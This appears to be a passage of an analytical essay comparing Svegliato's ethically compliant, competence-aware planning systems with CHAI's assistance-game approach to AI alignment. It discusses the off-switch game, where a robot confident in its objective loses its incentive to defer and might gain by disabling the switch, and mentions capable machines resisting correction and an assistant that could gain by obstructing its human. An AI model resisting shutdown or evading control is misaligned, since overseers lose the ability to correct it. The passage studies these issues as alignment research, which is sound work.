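This is a sensible way to earn independence, but it depends on what the robot's description of its situation includes. If the description leaves out people and all 19 approvals came in empty corridors, the robot will go on acting independently among people, even though the approvals were correct only for empty corridors.

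### Hazards nobody listed

For both the car and the rover, the designer lists the hazards in advance. The system calls a person by default when it meets an unlisted hazard, but this works only if it detects that something is wrong.

A school bus that is letting children off stops and goes repeatedly, like a garbage truck. The car's belief divides all the probability among four possibilities, none of which is "something else". As the car watches the bus, the belief settles on "dynamic obstacle" and the car passes with caution, which is illegal in the United States while the bus's red lights are flashing. It doesn't call the driver, because its belief shows little uncertainty. In the simulation, the three unrecognised obstacles did lead to calls to the driver, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the car confidently misidentifies an obstacle.

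If the designer added an entry for unknown obstacles, applying Bayes' rule would require guessing the probability of each observation given an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

Listing hazards is normal practice in safety engineering, so it would be unfair to fault Svegliato for it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives hazard analysis as the first step in assessing most safety-critical systems, before anyone estimates risks or designs protections. But the possibility of missing a hazard matters more for his work than for a factory press, because he wants systems to operate for long periods in the open world, where the list is least likely to be complete.

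Some of his former colleagues have tried to do without a list of failures. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) first train a robot to predict errors in its own perception. In a new place, the robot then learns which of those errors make its tasks fail. The method did better in simulation than a baseline that used failure statistics, and the researchers also tested it on real robots among obstacles and terrain that are hard to perceive. It removes the need to name each failure only when failures begin with perception, so it would not cover a car that sees a school bus correctly but overtakes it anyway.

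An agent that recognises a new situation must also decide what to do about it. Jones, Wray and Laird argued in 2026 that autonomous systems will inevitably meet situations in which no available action satisfies all their rules, laws, norms and goals. An agent must then construct new courses of action and justify one of them, perhaps with knowledge from outside its training. An exception handler can't do this, because its designer wrote it for a particular kind of exception. A person called to help may be able to solve the problem, if there is time.

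### Learned metareasoning in 2026

Recent research has made metareasoning more flexible, mostly to improve efficiency. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (2026), object that most existing methods control only how long an agent thinks before it starts to act. Their system learns to control its reasoning while it is acting. One of their examples is a robot in a radioactive area, where stopping to think prolongs its exposure to radiation. Their earlier paper, *Stop! Planner Time*, used records of past planning to predict how good a plan would become with more time.

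Kherrour's (2026) thesis, *Adaptive Meta-Reasoning for Algorithm Selection in Cognitive Agent Architectures*, comes closer to Svegliato's concern with failed assumptions. Kherrour starts from the premise that an agent that commits to one algorithm at design time may do badly when conditions differ from what its designers assumed, so it should choose its algorithm as it runs. Learning can improve that choice and spares the designer from specifying when each algorithm is best. The agent still needs at least one algorithm that suits the new conditions.

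In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) plans for a robot on the Moon. The proof of safety relies on one stated assumption and on no property of the planner. A separate check runs just before the robot carries out an action, so the proof holds however long the planner takes. Svegliato's car, by contrast, needs an accurate profile of every handler it might use. Foundation models are hard to profile, so the separate check looks like the better choice for them.

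The check's remaining weakness is the physical evidence it uses, which the researchers suggest strengthening with several camera views and independent hardware interlocks. Their simulated trials kept the sun at a fixed height and treated observation errors as independent. Near the lunar poles, one long shadow could mislead several cameras at once, and the researchers list low-angle shadows and correlated obstructions among the things to test next. A monitor that can detect when a proof's assumptions fail would therefore still be useful.

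### Doubt about the model and doubt about the objective

All these monitors check whether a system's model of the world is accurate. A system whose MDP has the wrong transition probabilities will eventually observe something it didn't expect, but it may never do so if only the reward, which is its objective, is wrong. The car that drives past a crowd at 35 miles per hour because its reward counts only travel time will see the crowd it expected and arrive when it expected to, and its navigation process will return a success signal.

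A designer can add "crowd ahead" to the list of exceptions and write a handler that slows the car down. But then a person has already noticed the flaw in the objective, and the monitor only carries out the correction.

The same limit affects how these systems use people. Svegliato's car hands over to the driver because the driver can get past an obstacle that the car can't, whereas CHAI's researchers want a machine to defer to a person because the person knows more about what the machine should be trying to achieve. Competence-aware systems come closer to this, since someone who stops a robot from entering a hospital room may be objecting to the intrusion rather than to its driving. But the system responds by asking more often in such rooms and doesn't learn to value privacy.

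Research at Amherst has addressed the objective more directly. In a 2022 article by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, a system learns, partly from human feedback, a penalty for harmful side effects that its designers left out of its objective. The task has priority, and the system may give up only a set amount of task performance to avoid them. Svegliato's ethics papers instead put the moral principle before the task. Saisubramanian also co-wrote the rover paper, so the group was working on both kinds of doubt, though in separate systems.

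AI safety should include preventing failures caused by wrong assumptions, which Svegliato's monitors address. A machine with an excellent objective would still injure people if it mistook a crowd for an empty road. The monitors contribute little directly to preventing capable systems from pursuing the wrong goal, and one that keeps the model accurate could even make such a system better at reaching that goal. But robots already fail because of wrong assumptions. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, a 2024 thesis from the University of Maryland, notes that path planners that are perfect in theory sometimes fail because of how they interact with a robot's perception and mapping software.

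Engineers can also test a monitor by parking a truck in front of the car, covering a camera or pouring sand under a rover's wheels, then counting how often the system responds in time. Designing such a test for an objective is much harder, because the people affected may disagree about what counts as a failure.

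## Fixed ethical theories and learned human values

To deal with wrong objectives, CHAI proposes to stop giving machines a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A machine that pursues the stated objective may therefore harm them, and a capable one may also resist correction. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

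Russell hopes to derive good conduct from these principles instead of listing it. Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics tells a robot to protect its own existence. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls that law "strictly unnecessary". A machine that serves people already has a reason to keep working whenever its work is useful to them.

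Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the car can learn more about which reward function is right. If it gives a 50% probability to each of two reward functions and can never learn more, its best policy is the one for an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average of the two.

The assistance game adds this possibility by putting a second decision maker into the MDP. In each state s, the human takes an action aᴴ and the machine an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine's best policy maximises the expected total

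E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

where the average is taken over θ as well as over events. The human's actions depend on θ, so the machine can learn from them by Bayes' rule. The human may also act partly to teach the machine.

### When a machine has a reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small game to work out when a robot gains by deferring to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the robot doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is

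Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational. It is positive if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose a car could take a shortcut. It assigns a 90% probability to U = 2, where the passenger is glad to save time, and 10% to U = −10, where the passenger strongly objects. Taking the shortcut without asking is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because a rational passenger will refuse in the bad case.

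If the car is certain that U = 2, asking and acting are both worth 2. If the passenger answers wrongly one time in twenty, the value of asking falls to 1.9, so the car does better by going ahead. The uncertain car would still ask this passenger, because asking is worth 1.66 to it. It would stop asking only if the passenger were wrong more than about 36% of the time. Going ahead without asking can be right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

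Uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants makes a robot less useful, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to defer and one that is too inefficient to help. The original game covers a single decision in which the person's response is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needed and then deciding.

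### The objection to choosing the ethics in advance

An ethically compliant system in Svegliato's sense is certain of its moral principle. From Russell's position, one can build the following objection to it:

1. Developers choose the ethical theory and its encoding before the system goes into use.
2. People disagree about ethical theories, and every encoding simplifies the theory.
3. A system that is certain of its constraints has no reason to ask whether they are wrong.
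4. The system can therefore comply with its moral principle and still be misaligned with what people value.

No published critic appears to have made this objection to Svegliato by name. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman made a similar objection to a different system in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), five years before the main ethics paper. That system uses logical rules to reject certain commands. They expected fixed principles to fail in some new situations, and objected that such a system can't learn ethics as it operates. Svegliato and colleagues cite them on the difficulty of using logic in complex systems, but their own method also fixes its principles in advance.

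Svegliato and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory to developers. In their paper's ethics statement, they write that the method does not replace careful deliberation about the theory, its encoding and its settings. They warn developers against choosing a system because it is easy to implement, and they want continual feedback from a range of stakeholders.

Nashed and colleagues suggest requiring the policy to satisfy several moral principles at once when stakeholders disagree. This works only if the principles are compatible. On the single road described earlier, residents might insist on an expected penalty of at most 0.4, and a hospital might insist that patients arrive in 5 minutes on average. The fastest policy within the penalty limit takes 5.2 minutes, so no policy satisfies both. The method would reveal the conflict, but people would still have to settle it. Nashed and colleagues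 think that such questions call for meetings with the people affected, and that online surveys are not specific enough.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* has the planner handle some of the disagreement. It uses hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a decision by imagining how it would look in hindsight after each possible outcome. The developers still supply the theories.

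Disagreement between people is just as hard for CHAI's approach. A basic assistance game has one human and one θ, but a car affects passengers, pedestrians and residents who want different things. Russell lists several open problems, including how to compare one person's preferences with another's, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to decide for someone whose preferences change. A developer who picks a formula for combining preferences has also made an ethical choice in advance.

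The point about certainty is harder for Svegliato to answer. In his optimisation problem, the moral principle ρ is a given function that no observation can change. Asking whether it is right would take time and gain nothing, so the best policy never includes asking. A passenger who shouts at the car to slow down has no effect unless the developer has included shouting in the model.

A defender of the method could reply that a machine can be obedient without being uncertain. If the developer makes "off switch disabled" a forbidden state, the car will never take an action that could lead to that state according to its model, however confident it is that the passenger is wrong. In this respect the constraint is firmer than the incentive in the off-switch game, which can disappear when the machine is confident and the person is unreliable. But the developer must anticipate every way the car could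 escape control, and the ban gives the car no reason to report its own uncertainty.

Svegliato and colleagues accept the objection's conclusion, writing that a compliant system may still have undesirable consequences if its ethical framework and ethical context don't reflect what stakeholders value. The remaining disagreement is over how to correct the system. Svegliato and colleagues expect developers to consult people and revise it. In CHAI's 2022 report, Russell defines the new model partly by the flow of preference information from human to machine at run time. Learning at run time is faster and can deal with situations that nobody discussed beforehand, while a revision lets people check the new rule before it takes effect.

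CHAI has also allowed for the slower process. In autumn 2022, according to Russell, it held a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI alongside a sister workshop on ethical design. The ethical design workshop covered principles and governance, while CHAI's covered how to build systems that could put the results into practice.

### What observed behaviour can justify

Svegliato and colleagues object that ethics learned from rewards and penalties "can lack stability or interpretability". They report no experiment on this, but it is plausible. A developer can read a list of forbidden states, check that it covers the roads around schools, and expect it to be the same next month, whereas what a system learns depends on its data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation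 from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

Svegliato's virtue-ethics framework is also based on exemplars' behaviour, but the system copies what they did without inferring what they cared about. If no exemplar was in a given state, the framework permits no action there, so the car has to avoid that state. A system that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations could work out what to do in new states, though it might get this wrong.

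Kim and colleagues argue that observation can't justify ethical principles. The word "values" can mean either what people find desirable or ethical principles. Observation can reveal what people find desirable, but the fact that they do something or approve of it doesn't make it right. Inferring that it does is what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. In a 2016 article for *Scientific American*, Russell's first principle was that machines should realise "human values". The later version says "human preferences", which fits the first meaning better.

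Russell doesn't commit the fallacy in its simplest form. He starts from the principle that machines should serve human preferences, which is already a claim about what ought to happen, and uses observation only to learn what those preferences are. Kim and colleagues anticipate a premise of this sort and reject it, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

The point about cheating applies mainly to machines that imitate people. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and might have learned to jostle people if it had trained on a crowded New York street. A machine that infers preferences could learn that people dislike being jostled, even those who jostle others. Slavery is a more serious problem for this approach, because slaveholders did want it. Russell could also count the preferences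 of the enslaved people, but the moral conclusion would then depend on a principle about whose preferences count, which nobody can establish by observation.

This argument doesn't show that Svegliato's method is right either, because a developer's choice of theory is also just a fact about a person, and the method doesn't justify that choice. Kim and colleagues also object to an earlier proposal to use ethical rules as constraints on what a machine learns from observation. They argue that learning moral norms this way repeats the fallacy, and that if the machine learns facts instead, those facts can't become obligations.

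In their own scheme, an ethical principle sets a condition, and observation helps show whether an action meets it. For example, an ambulance driver may use the siren on every trip only if sirens would still speed ambulances up if every ambulance driver did this. Evidence about how motorists would react can help show whether they would. Svegliato's method could similarly use observation to estimate how often speeding injures someone, while leaving the duty to avoid injury unchanged.

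Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a middle position in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI system should meet the normative standards for its role, and that it can use people's preferences as data to learn those standards. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which may differ from what its user prefers. For a self-driving car, the standard might be how a good driver would drive, so a passenger's impatience would not justify speeding. With this approach, no one has to write down the whole standard in advance, but someone must still decide what a role requires, and the accepted standards for a role can be bad.

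### A car whose rules leave out wildlife

Svegliato and colleagues mention a car whose ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife, and they recommend stating this in the owner's manual. A driver who reads the manual will know to watch for deer, but the car will still comply with its moral principle when it passes a deer at the roadside at full speed.

A car that learns preferences could do better. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that its passenger cares about wildlife. Passengers who care brake near a deer 80% of the time, and those who don't care happen to brake there 5% of the time. After the passenger brakes near one deer, the probability rises to 46%, and after a second deer it reaches 93%. The car may be careful even before then, since Russell expects a machine in an assistance game to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know.

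All of this depends on the initial 5%. If the car starts with zero probability that wildlife matters, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero however often the passenger brakes. The braking will instead raise the probability of some other preference, perhaps a dislike of speed on country roads. The car will then slow down on empty country roads and fail to slow down for a deer in a suburb. Designers who forget wildlife when they write rules can just as easily omit it from the possible preferences.

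The preference learner therefore has an advantage only if it can represent the possibility that wildlife matters. This still requires less of the designer than Svegliato's method does, because the designer does not have to know whether wildlife matters or how much.

In another respect, Svegliato's approach is better for the deer. Russell's first principle counts only human preferences, so the deer matters only if some person cares about it. Nashed and colleagues point out that many forms of utilitarianism include animals in the moral community because they are sentient. A developer could therefore include deer in the ethical context even if no passenger cared about them.

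### Svegliato's work on learning from people

At CHAI, Svegliato worked on how machines can learn what people want. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), which he wrote with Rachel Freedman, Peter Barnett and Russell, is about learning a reward from people who compare pairs of options. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so the system picks the questions that it expects to be most informative. It assumes that a teacher usually chooses the better option but sometimes makes a mistake:

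P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and β measures how reliable the teacher is. A less reliable teacher can be more informative. With β = 20, a teacher almost always chooses A whether it is better by 0.5 or by 2. With β = 1, the teacher chooses A 62% of the time when it is better by 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is better by 2, so repeated answers also show how much better A is.

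In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), Svegliato and his co-authors let the system choose which teacher to ask for feedback. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, doesn't allow this. In a conference-recommendation task, the system consistently earned more reward when it chose the teacher than when it was given one at random.

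Both papers deal mainly with differences in how reliable people are. The teachers share one underlying reward, so a teacher who disagrees with the others is more likely to be mistaken. This is reasonable when the question has a right answer that some people know better than others. It doesn't help when residents and passengers understand a road equally well but want different things from it.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Svegliato and Russell, applied assistance games to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The house stands in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes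 a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about an unknown house were usually wrong and lost it points. They then tried rewarding it only for its own actions. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building. The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house.

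AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. From the two players' actions so far, a neural network estimates which block the human wants at each position and what the human will do next. It also identifies promising actions and estimates the future reward. The program then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, but uses these predictions because the goal is hidden.

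To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues built a simulated human from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combining imitation of their actions with planning. The table compares assistants working with this simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
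| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They also tested it with 16 real people, each of whom built the same house alone and with three different assistants, in varying order. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-based assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, so when a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

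This is good evidence that assistance games can work on problems far larger than the early examples. It doesn't show that they are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues found full RLHF hard to apply to the game and compared AssistanceZero only with simpler methods. Each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals is also just an arrangement of blocks, so none can represent that a player would enjoy building the roof alone. The assistant therefore can't learn this, just as a car can't learn about wildlife that its model leaves out.

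None of the three papers appears to combine a learned objective with a separate moral constraint. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model through an assistance game in which a second model judges whether the assistant has completed the user's task. Their outline includes no separate constraint for harmful tasks.

A combination is easy to write down, with V_θ(π) as the value of policy π to someone whose preferences are θ:

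maximise E[V_θ(π)] over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) = moral

A car built this way could learn how much its passengers care about speed, comfort and scenery, but would refuse to speed past a school however much they wanted it to. It would have a reason to ask about θ but not about ρ, so it would not correct a moral principle that left out wildlife. The designer could make the car uncertain about ρ too and let it learn from its passengers, but an impatient passenger might then teach it to relax a rule that protects other people.
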